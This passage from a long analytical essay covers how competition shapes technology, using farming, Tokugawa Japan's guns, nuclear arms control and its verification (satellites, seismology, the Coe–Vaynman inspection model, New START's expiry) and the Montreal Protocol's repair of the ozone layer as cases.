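Matranga more strongly challenges the idea that farming made people worse off. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", and Assadi answers that it can't have been a mistake because no one chose it for humanity. Matranga argues that settling could leave a band better off even in the long run, despite the smaller meals. If so, people in very seasonal places might have voted to settle, and their case would fit Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future badly. The definition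 fits much better where farmers moved in and foragers lost their land. Matranga finds that farming reached the more seasonal parts of western Eurasia sooner, but his dates for 750 sites show only when farming appeared there, not whether foragers took it up or farmers replaced them.

Another defence of farming is that it made much later advances possible. Farming supported more people, and some of them could specialise in something other than getting food. Without that specialisation, people would probably not have developed writing, universities or vaccines. In Ohio State University's *How the last 12,000 years have shaped what humans are today* (2023), Larsen himself says the shift to farming "changed everything", though the article also traces many of modern society's worst problems to it.

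This is a good argument that farming benefited people alive today, but it doesn't show that anyone chose farming, since vaccines arrived some 400 generations after the first harvests. Farming also only made the later gains possible, and people still had to invent the medicine. The lasting result of farming itself was more food from the same land, which for most of the time since mainly meant more people.

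### Competition as a general explanation

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a general version of this explanation in an article on technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people shape technology. Many scholars of technology reject this view because, when they look closely at an invention, they find people arguing about it and making choices. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, depending on the scale. People have a lot of choice about a particular invention, but over centuries and across many societies, military and economic competition limits which choices survive. He calls this military–economic adaptationism.

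Competition between societies spreads technologies and ways of organising in much the same way as it spread farming. Societies try different options, and those that choose one less effective in war or trade come under pressure to copy their rivals. If they refuse, they may lose territory or disappear. Over time, the surviving societies look as if technology had dictated how they live, even though none was forced to make any particular choice. What competition favours can also change. Early farmers won partly because they had more people, but a future state might gain an advantage by depending less on its people.

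Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, apply similar reasoning to modern states, which get most of their technology from abroad. They argue that leaders push harder for adoption when competition between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. But the explanation is easy to overuse. If the survival of a practice is always taken as proof that it gave an advantage, no case could count against the theory. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns military historians that they can slip into determinism without noticing.

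### Japan and the gun

Japan is a useful test because it spent two centuries with little foreign competition and then suddenly faced a lot of it. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family won control around 1600, its government restricted the making and ownership of guns, and in the 1630s it cut off most contact with Europeans. Japanese guns changed little for the next two hundred years. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1868 Japanese armies were fighting each other with imported rifles and artillery.

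Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story famous and presented it as proof that a society can give up an advanced weapon. Dafoe's theory suggests that Japan could do so safely only while no rival could take advantage.

Historians of Japan broadly accept the account of rearmament, but many reject the idea that the country had given up guns. In a 2009 article on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, David Howell shows that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to scare off or shoot the animals that ate their crops. The government and the regional lords also kept guns. Controlling who could have them helped the rulers keep order, and with no wars to fight, nobody had much reason to pay for better ones.

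This correction supports Dafoe's theory, because Japan's military technology stagnated when competition stopped and advanced quickly when it returned, as the theory predicts. But if peace is enough to explain the stagnation, Japan is poor evidence for Perrin's lesson that isolation lets a society deliberately refuse a weapon. The rearmament was only partly a response to foreigners, since the regional lords who overthrew the Tokugawa government in 1868 were also arming against it.

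## Nuclear weapons and the satellites that made treaties checkable

Japan's rulers could go without modernizing their guns for two centuries because no foreign army invaded. The United States and the Soviet Union could not do the same after 1945, because each expected the other to be able to destroy its cities soon. Within forty years they had built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. New technology fed this arms race, but it also helped slow it. In the same decades, the two countries learned to photograph each other's missiles from orbit and to detect distant explosions from vibrations in the ground, which made the first limits on nuclear weapons possible.

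### Why both sides build

Suppose each government ranks the possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Its best result is to have nuclear weapons when its rival has none (4), and its worst is the reverse (1). It prefers neither side building them (3) to both building them (2), because the weapons are expensive and dangerous. In each cell, the first number is the United States' ranking and the second is the Soviet Union's.

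| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the Soviet Union holds back, the United States gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the Soviet Union builds, the United States gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, and the Soviet Union faces the same choice. So both build and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Models of teams racing to build AI have a similar structure.

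The table assumes that each side wants an advantage over the other, but fear alone can also lead both to arm. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one country takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe, so that they arm as well. Suppose neither country wants to dominate, and being the only one armed is worth just 2.5. If each trusts the other to hold back, both will. But if a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) and building is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so building is better whenever p is below two-thirds. A peaceful country that is only 60% sure its neighbour will hold back will therefore arm, and the neighbour will take this as a reason to do the same.

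In the first table, an agreement would raise both sides from 2 to 3, but each could gain a point by breaking it. An agreement is possible because governments face the choice again every year. If a country cheats, and its rival finds out after a year and starts building too, the cheater gains one point that year and loses one in every later year. If the rival needs ten years to find out, the cheater gains for a decade and may end up too far ahead for any punishment to matter. An agreement therefore depends heavily on verification, meaning how well each side can check that the other is keeping it.

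### The proposals of 1946

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, led a committee on the control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its panel of advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the reasoning. They concluded that a ban on bombs policed by inspectors would fail. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so inspectors would have to guess what the owner of a legal plant meant to do with the plutonium.

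Their report proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the large reactors. An inspector who found a country running its own enrichment plant would not need to establish what it was for, because no country could lawfully have one. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the other countries would have some warning and would still have plants on theirs.

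Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, took the plan to the United Nations in June. He added that violators must face certain punishment and that no great power could use its veto to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union by proposing the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying all nuclear weapons first and working out the controls later.

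Either order required one side to take a large risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its bomb research while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would destroy the world's only nuclear weapons and have no way to check that nobody was making more. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

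A better inspection scheme might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and many historians doubt that he would have given it up under any terms on offer. The United States kept making bombs during the talks and tested two of them at Bikini Atoll in July 1946.

### Growing stockpiles and two false alarms

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, when the United States had fewer than 200. By 1960 the United States had about 18,000 and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967, while the Soviet one kept growing to roughly 40,000 in the mid-1980s, when the world total was between 60,000 and 70,000. The security dilemma explains why both countries built nuclear weapons, but it doesn't explain very well why they built so many. The United States kept building when it had about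 ten times as many as the Soviet Union, partly because its army, navy and air force each wanted their own.

Both countries also kept many missiles ready to launch within minutes, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. This left very little time to check whether a warning was real.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Missile crews went on alert and fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without him on board. Officers then checked directly with the early-warning satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

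On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet warning system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches, and he didn't fully trust the new satellites. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off their sensors. The popular story that Petrov alone saved the world goes too far, because he had no power to launch anything himself and his superiors could also have doubted the report, though they would have had only minutes to do so.

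Governments put up warning satellites to improve their foresight. In 1979 the satellites helped to expose a mistake, and in 1983 they produced one.

### Deterrence or luck

The superpowers never went to war with each other, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Supporters of deterrence credit the weapons, because a leader who expects to lose his own cities in return has an overwhelming reason not to attack. Great powers had fought two world wars in the thirty years before 1945. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed away from a war that earlier leaders might have risked.

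The political scientist John Mueller has argued that nuclear weapons made little difference, because the memory of the Second World War and general satisfaction with its outcome were enough to stop the superpowers from fighting another. His claim is hard to test because no one can observe how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons.

According to the argument from luck, leaders were afraid of nuclear war, but fear couldn't protect them from mistakes or from things they didn't know. In 1962 American officials were considering an invasion of Cuba. They didn't know that Soviet forces there already had short-range nuclear weapons, so those weapons could not deter the Americans.

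Eighty years without nuclear war is only limited evidence that the risk is low. At a risk of 3% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years would be 0.97^80, or about 9%, so the record is fairly strong evidence against a risk that high. But the chance would be about 45% at 1% a year and about 92% at 0.1%, so the record is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. At 1% a year, a nuclear war in the next eighty years would still be more likely than not, because this kind of state risk accumulates.

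The false alarms don't settle the matter either. Warning systems failed, but people caught the failures, and a believer in deterrence can find this reassuring. The degree of reassurance depends on how many independent checks stood between the error and a launch. There were several in 1979, and there may have been few in 1983. Although deterrence is a good explanation of why no leader started a nuclear war on purpose, it doesn't explain well why none started by mistake. The readiness it seems to require also gives people less time to discover their mistakes.

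### What the photographs showed

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets were also far ahead in long-range missiles. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. US intelligence had very little evidence about Soviet missiles. Its U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

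That August a US satellite called Corona dropped a capsule of exposed film over the Pacific, and an aircraft caught it in mid-air. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. In June 1961 American analysts still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, with more photographs, they cut this to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four, and the missile gap was in the United States' favor.

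This was a gain in foresight, but it did not stop the arms race. The Kennedy administration still deployed about a thousand of its new Minuteman missiles. It also publicly announced the American lead, and many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to offset that lead. Knowing that a rival is weak can calm a government, but it can also tempt it to attack. During a crisis over Berlin that September, White House staff had studied a surprise attack on the Soviet nuclear forces, which looked feasible only because the photographs showed how few there were.

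### Tests that nobody could check

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check them. Instruments abroad could pick up radioactive fallout from an explosion in the air, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake on the seismographs of the time. By the end of the talks, the United States wanted about seven inspections of suspicious sites a year. The Soviet Union offered two or three and thought more would amount to spying.

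The treaty ended most of the fallout from nuclear testing, a lasting benefit to public health worldwide. But it did little to slow weapons development, because testing moved underground. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests ever carried out were underground, most of them after 1963.

Governments then paid for a great deal of seismology. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from two masses of rock sliding past each other. An explosion therefore makes stronger compression waves relative to its surface waves than an earthquake does, and with enough good stations seismologists can use this ratio to tell the two apart. By 2006 an international network could detect North Korea's first test, which had the force of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT.

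A treaty banning all tests had already opened for signature in 1996. Better instruments had removed the main obstacle to a full ban in 1963, the difficulty of verifying underground tests, but political obstacles have kept the treaty from entering into force. Several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Most nuclear powers still stopped testing in the 1990s.

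### Counting launchers from orbit

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their own missiles in May 1972. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each agreed to build almost no defences against the other's missiles. In a second agreement, meant to last five years, they froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side would verify compliance with its "national technical means", a euphemism for spy satellites and other remote sensors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. Talks about a similar freeze had failed in 1964, when the United States still thought it would need inspectors on Soviet soil. By 1972 its satellites could reliably count missile silos, but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

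The superpowers had reasons for the deal besides being able to check compliance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration used the missile defence treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), Cameron writes that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which they feared could make war more likely. An agreement between a weapon's two main owners can serve them well without serving everyone the weapon threatens.

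### Several warheads on one missile

The 1972 freeze had a large gap because it limited launchers but not warheads. The United States had begun to put several warheads on a single missile, each able to hit a different target, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. The number of launchers stayed about the same while the number of warheads multiplied. Satellite photographs of a silo can't show how many warheads are under the missile's nose cone.

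Multiple warheads also made striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys about 80 enemy missiles and has none left, while the enemy still has about 20. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can send two warheads at each silo by firing only 20 missiles. Two warheads have a 96% chance of destroying a silo, so the victim keeps about four missiles and the attacker keeps 80.

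The victim can make the same calculation, and in a crisis it may decide to fire before it loses its weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives this pressure as a reason many experts consider the technology one of the most destabilising in nuclear strategy. Real arsenals are less vulnerable than the one in the example because they include submarines, which an attacker would struggle to find.

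The negotiators of the 1970s partly solved the counting problem by treating every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it. Each side could watch the other's tests from a distance. Later treaties let inspectors look at the front end of selected missiles. Getting rid of multiple-warhead missiles proved harder. The START II treaty of 1993 would have eliminated the land-based intercontinental ones, but the United States and Russia never implemented it, and Russia withdrew in 2002 (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026).

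### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Satellites were unusually well suited to monitoring missile silos. In most cases, a country can only prove that it is keeping an arms agreement by letting others inspect what it has. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason countries so seldom limit their weapons. Their failure to agree needs explaining, because rivals could often end up in the same relative position for much less money if they agreed to build less. In 2016, the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2% of everything it produced.

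Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete, because a country that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. But inspectors looking for banned weapons will also see things like how well a base is guarded or how few shells are in the depot. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would do better to use the information to attack.

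In their model, one country might arm in secret and the other watches. If we leave out the lower value that governments place on later years, the first country will keep the agreement when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the work if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two countries save by having an agreement, all of which can be used to reward compliance. G is what the cheater gains by having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of a year's work. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, which is certain once the weapon is finished, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

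With made-up values of 10% for λ, 20 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, the temptation is 4, and an 11% chance of detection each year is enough. Doubling the weapon's value, G, to 100 raises the temptation to 9 and the required chance of detection to about 39%. Suppose that any inspection with more than a 30% chance of detection would expose the country to attack. An agreement is then possible for the first weapon, with a chance of detection between 11% and 30%, but not for the second, which requires about 39%.

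The model implies that if inspections revealed only cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon, because they could make the inspections as thorough as necessary. The obstacle in the model is that inspections can also expose other secrets kept near the weapon.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which take years to build and are almost impossible to hide, but they never limited aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian aeroplanes could switch to bombers, so checking a limit on aircraft would have required intrusive inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, giving France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

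Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

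A 1987 treaty shows that technology can ease the problem. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles, which were carried on vehicles that could move at night and evade satellites. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter its most secret factories. Its engineers developed a sensor for the gate of one Soviet missile plant. The agreement was possible because the sensor showed only whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, and revealed no technical details of the permitted ones.

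Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but fear of inspection may not explain all of that spending, because other obstacles were also present. The historical evidence is strongest where officials wrote down their worries at the time, as the British Admiralty did in 1932 and the CIA in 1951.

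Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, instead argues that no meaningful agreement is possible because the United States wants a stable world and its rivals want to change it. Coe and Vaynman would reply that even enemies should prefer to reach the same balance of power at a lower cost. That is a fair answer, since the superpowers signed several treaties while they were still enemies. But political relations clearly matter. In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, the American and Soviet presidents each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections.

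Detecting a violation is also useful only if someone responds. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the process of arms control. The history of the 1987 treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019, and Russia kept the missiles in service.

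### After New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year. Outlook India reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine then disrupted efforts to resume them. The treaty expired in February 2026.

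Nothing comparable has replaced it. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while the two countries negotiated, and his administration called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Six months after the expiry, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

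On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same declaration about nuclear war in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to prepare the way for the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991. Five nuclear powers, including these three, repeated it in 2022, but no treaty followed.

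Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about a fifth of the 1980s peak. The total is falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745, of which more than 2,000 were on missiles at high alert. Part of this rise reflects a revised estimate for Russia. The estimates will probably become less accurate, because the treaty no longer provides official figures on American and Russian forces.

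China had about 620 warheads, and it has resisted joining talks because, it argues, the United States and Russia have many times more. This imbalance makes an agreement difficult even if each country can count the others' weapons. Under a treaty that kept the United States level with Russia, the United States would have fewer weapons than Russia and China combined. Equal limits for all three would require either deep American and Russian cuts or a large Chinese build-up.

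The end of New START is hard to explain with a strict reading of Coe and Vaynman, whose main model has only two countries. American and Russian satellites are much better than they were in 1972, so the two governments should at least be able to agree on a limit for silos and submarines. They may want different things from China, or they may not want an agreement at all. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) suggests that we need to ask whether rivals are willing to negotiate before we ask how to enforce an agreement.

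The Arms Control Association proposes that the three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to put extra warheads on their existing missiles. Satellites could do much of the checking for a freeze on silos, submarines and bombers. Checking the promise about warheads would require inspectors to look under the missiles' nose cones, which no American or Russian inspector has done in the other's country since March 2020.

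## The repair of the ozone layer

Damage to the ozone layer is probably the best example of a worldwide danger that technology created and then helped to end. Chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), other chemists worked out that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and industry then developed replacements. In 1987 governments signed a treaty on CFCs, and nearly every country has since given them up, whereas the nuclear treaties limited weapons that their owners wanted to keep.

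### A safe refrigerant

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and a leak could kill a family. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and his colleagues found that CFCs did the same job but were neither flammable nor poisonous. Midgley demonstrated this to an audience in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. Manufacturers later used CFCs in "aerosol sprays, foams, air conditioners, and refrigerators" (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025), and electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with them.

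CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, but for the same reason they don't break down near the ground. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found one of them, CFC-11, in the air almost everywhere he measured on a voyage to Antarctica and back, but he thought it was harmless.

### One chlorine atom, many ozone molecules

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually happened to these gases. They published the answer in *Nature* in 1974. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is, and strong ultraviolet light there splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) can then go through two reactions:

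Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom to a free oxygen atom and can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that does not destroy ozone. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

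Molina and Rowland calculated that if CFC production continued at the same rate, the world would eventually lose roughly a tenth of its ozone. Most of the loss was decades away, because the gases rise slowly and last a long time. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has an average lifetime of about a hundred years, so about 60% of what escapes is still in the air fifty years later. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone when they made the calculation, so it looks like an example of the long-range foresight that Karnofsky finds rare.

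The first response was partial. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast that about 16% of the ozone would eventually be lost. In 1984 it lowered that forecast to 2 to 4%, so the danger seemed to be shrinking just before it turned out to be much worse.

### The hole nobody predicted

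The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the amount overhead each October had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. (The popular story that the software deleted them is wrong, and NASA's scientists soon confirmed the hole from the stored data.)

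Extreme cold was the missing part of the explanation for the ozone loss over Antarctica. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent until it is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone once the sun returns in spring. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this in 1986, and research flights in August and September 1987 detected very high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was disappearing.

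Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had analysed the data from those flights, so the negotiators agreed to act without knowing for certain what had caused the hole. Scientists had identified the right chemicals thirteen years earlier, but their theory could not yet explain the alarming loss of ozone that had since been measured.

The original treaty would not have solved the problem. It required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and CFCs last so long that even half the emissions would have kept their concentration rising. But the parties could tighten the limits by a vote that bound everyone, without waiting for each country to ratify a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

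### What made the agreement hold

A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Governments therefore had few factories to watch and few firms to persuade. American producers opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 they came out in favour of international limits. They feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them alone and leave the market to European competitors. They could also expect to sell the replacements.

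Those replacements turned out to be affordable. Spray cans could use hydrocarbons such as butane, which were often cheaper. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning circuit boards. Refrigerators and air conditioners mostly moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. But the substitutes were not readily available when the talks began. DuPont had cut back its search for them around 1980 because it saw no market at the prices it would have to charge, and it was the treaty that created one.

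In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries. He uses estimates, made around the time of each agreement, of its costs and benefits to the United States.

| | Benefit to the US ($ billion) | Cost to the US ($ billion) | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
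| Montreal, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
| Montreal, US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | $0.04 |
| Kyoto, US acts alone | about 0 | 325 | about 0 |

(The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.)

Unlike the two sides in the nuclear arms race, who each did better by building weapons even if the other stopped, the United States on these estimates did better by giving up CFCs regardless of what other countries did, so it had no reason to cheat. Most of the Montreal benefit comes from the roughly five million skin cancer deaths that the US Environmental Protection Agency expected the treaty to prevent by 2165, and such a long forecast could easily be far off. But even if the benefits were a tenth as large, acting alone would have returned more than six dollars for each dollar spent. The Kyoto figures are much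 less reliable, because they come from an economic model of the late 1990s and most later estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide are many times higher.

The treaty gave smaller and poorer countries, which had less to gain by acting, a reason to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later some products containing them, from non-members, and had to stop selling CFCs to non-members. A country that stayed out to sell cheap refrigerators would lose its customers in member countries, and it would lose more of them as more countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this threat did much to make membership universal, although members hardly ever had to carry it out.

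China and India still held out because they planned to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes and had done little to cause the problem. In 1990 the rich countries set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992.

Even so, not everyone complied. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States, and Russia missed its deadline for phasing them out. Other governments then paid Russian producers to close their plants, and the plants had closed by the end of 2000. Arranging these closures would have been much harder if thousands of factories had been making CFCs.

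### The world without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated what would have happened if nobody had regulated CFCs. Their model combined atmospheric chemistry with winds and temperature, and they let the production of ozone-depleting chemicals grow by 3% a year from 1974. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Ozone holes lasted all year at the poles. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics cooled enough for the kind of ozone destruction seen over Antarctica to begin there. By 2060 summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

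In a 2021 study, Paul Young and colleagues included the effect on plants. Ultraviolet light damages plants, so they grow less and take up less carbon dioxide. In this simulation, the extra carbon dioxide left in the air would have warmed the world by 0.5 to 1°C by 2100, on top of about 1.7°C from the CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

These results assume that people would have kept making more CFCs for most of a century while the damage grew, which isn't very believable. They would probably have panicked at some point and banned CFCs, but because the gases last a hundred years, a late ban would have left several generations with the consequences. A shorter simulation by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues is easier to trust. They used the actual weather of recent years and found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 and the Arctic would have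 had a deep hole in 2011.

### When the ozone layer will recover

The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

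The Antarctic ozone hole may recover later than previously expected. In November 2025, scientists at NASA and NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, expected it to recover around the late 2060s. A year later, they expected it to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The UN's weather agency ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000.

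### Catching a cheat from the air

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 after 2006, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have been falling steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter. More of the excess was in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, and air samples from Hawaii suggested that it came from eastern Asia.

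Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then posed as buyers in China. Eighteen foam companies said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with wind models, to trace about half of the global increase to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

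Air sampling has a great advantage over arms inspections, because it can reveal a banned gas without exposing a factory's other secrets. But it was slow here. Five or six years passed between the first extra emissions and the first public report. A delay like that could be disastrous with nuclear weapons, but a few years of illegal foam-making probably set back the ozone layer's recovery by only a year or so. Finding the source also took some luck, because the Korean and Japanese stations happened to be downwind. Much of the world has no station close enough to identify a source.

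At their 2025 meeting the parties agreed to improve regional monitoring, but they could not agree on what to do about feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The treaty exempts feedstocks, so these emissions are legal. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the exemption assumed only 0.5% would escape. They estimate that about 3.6% does, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Feedstock use also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The higher leakage and the growth in use together delay the recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, a bigger setback than the Chinese foam makers caused.

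### The substitutes warmed the planet

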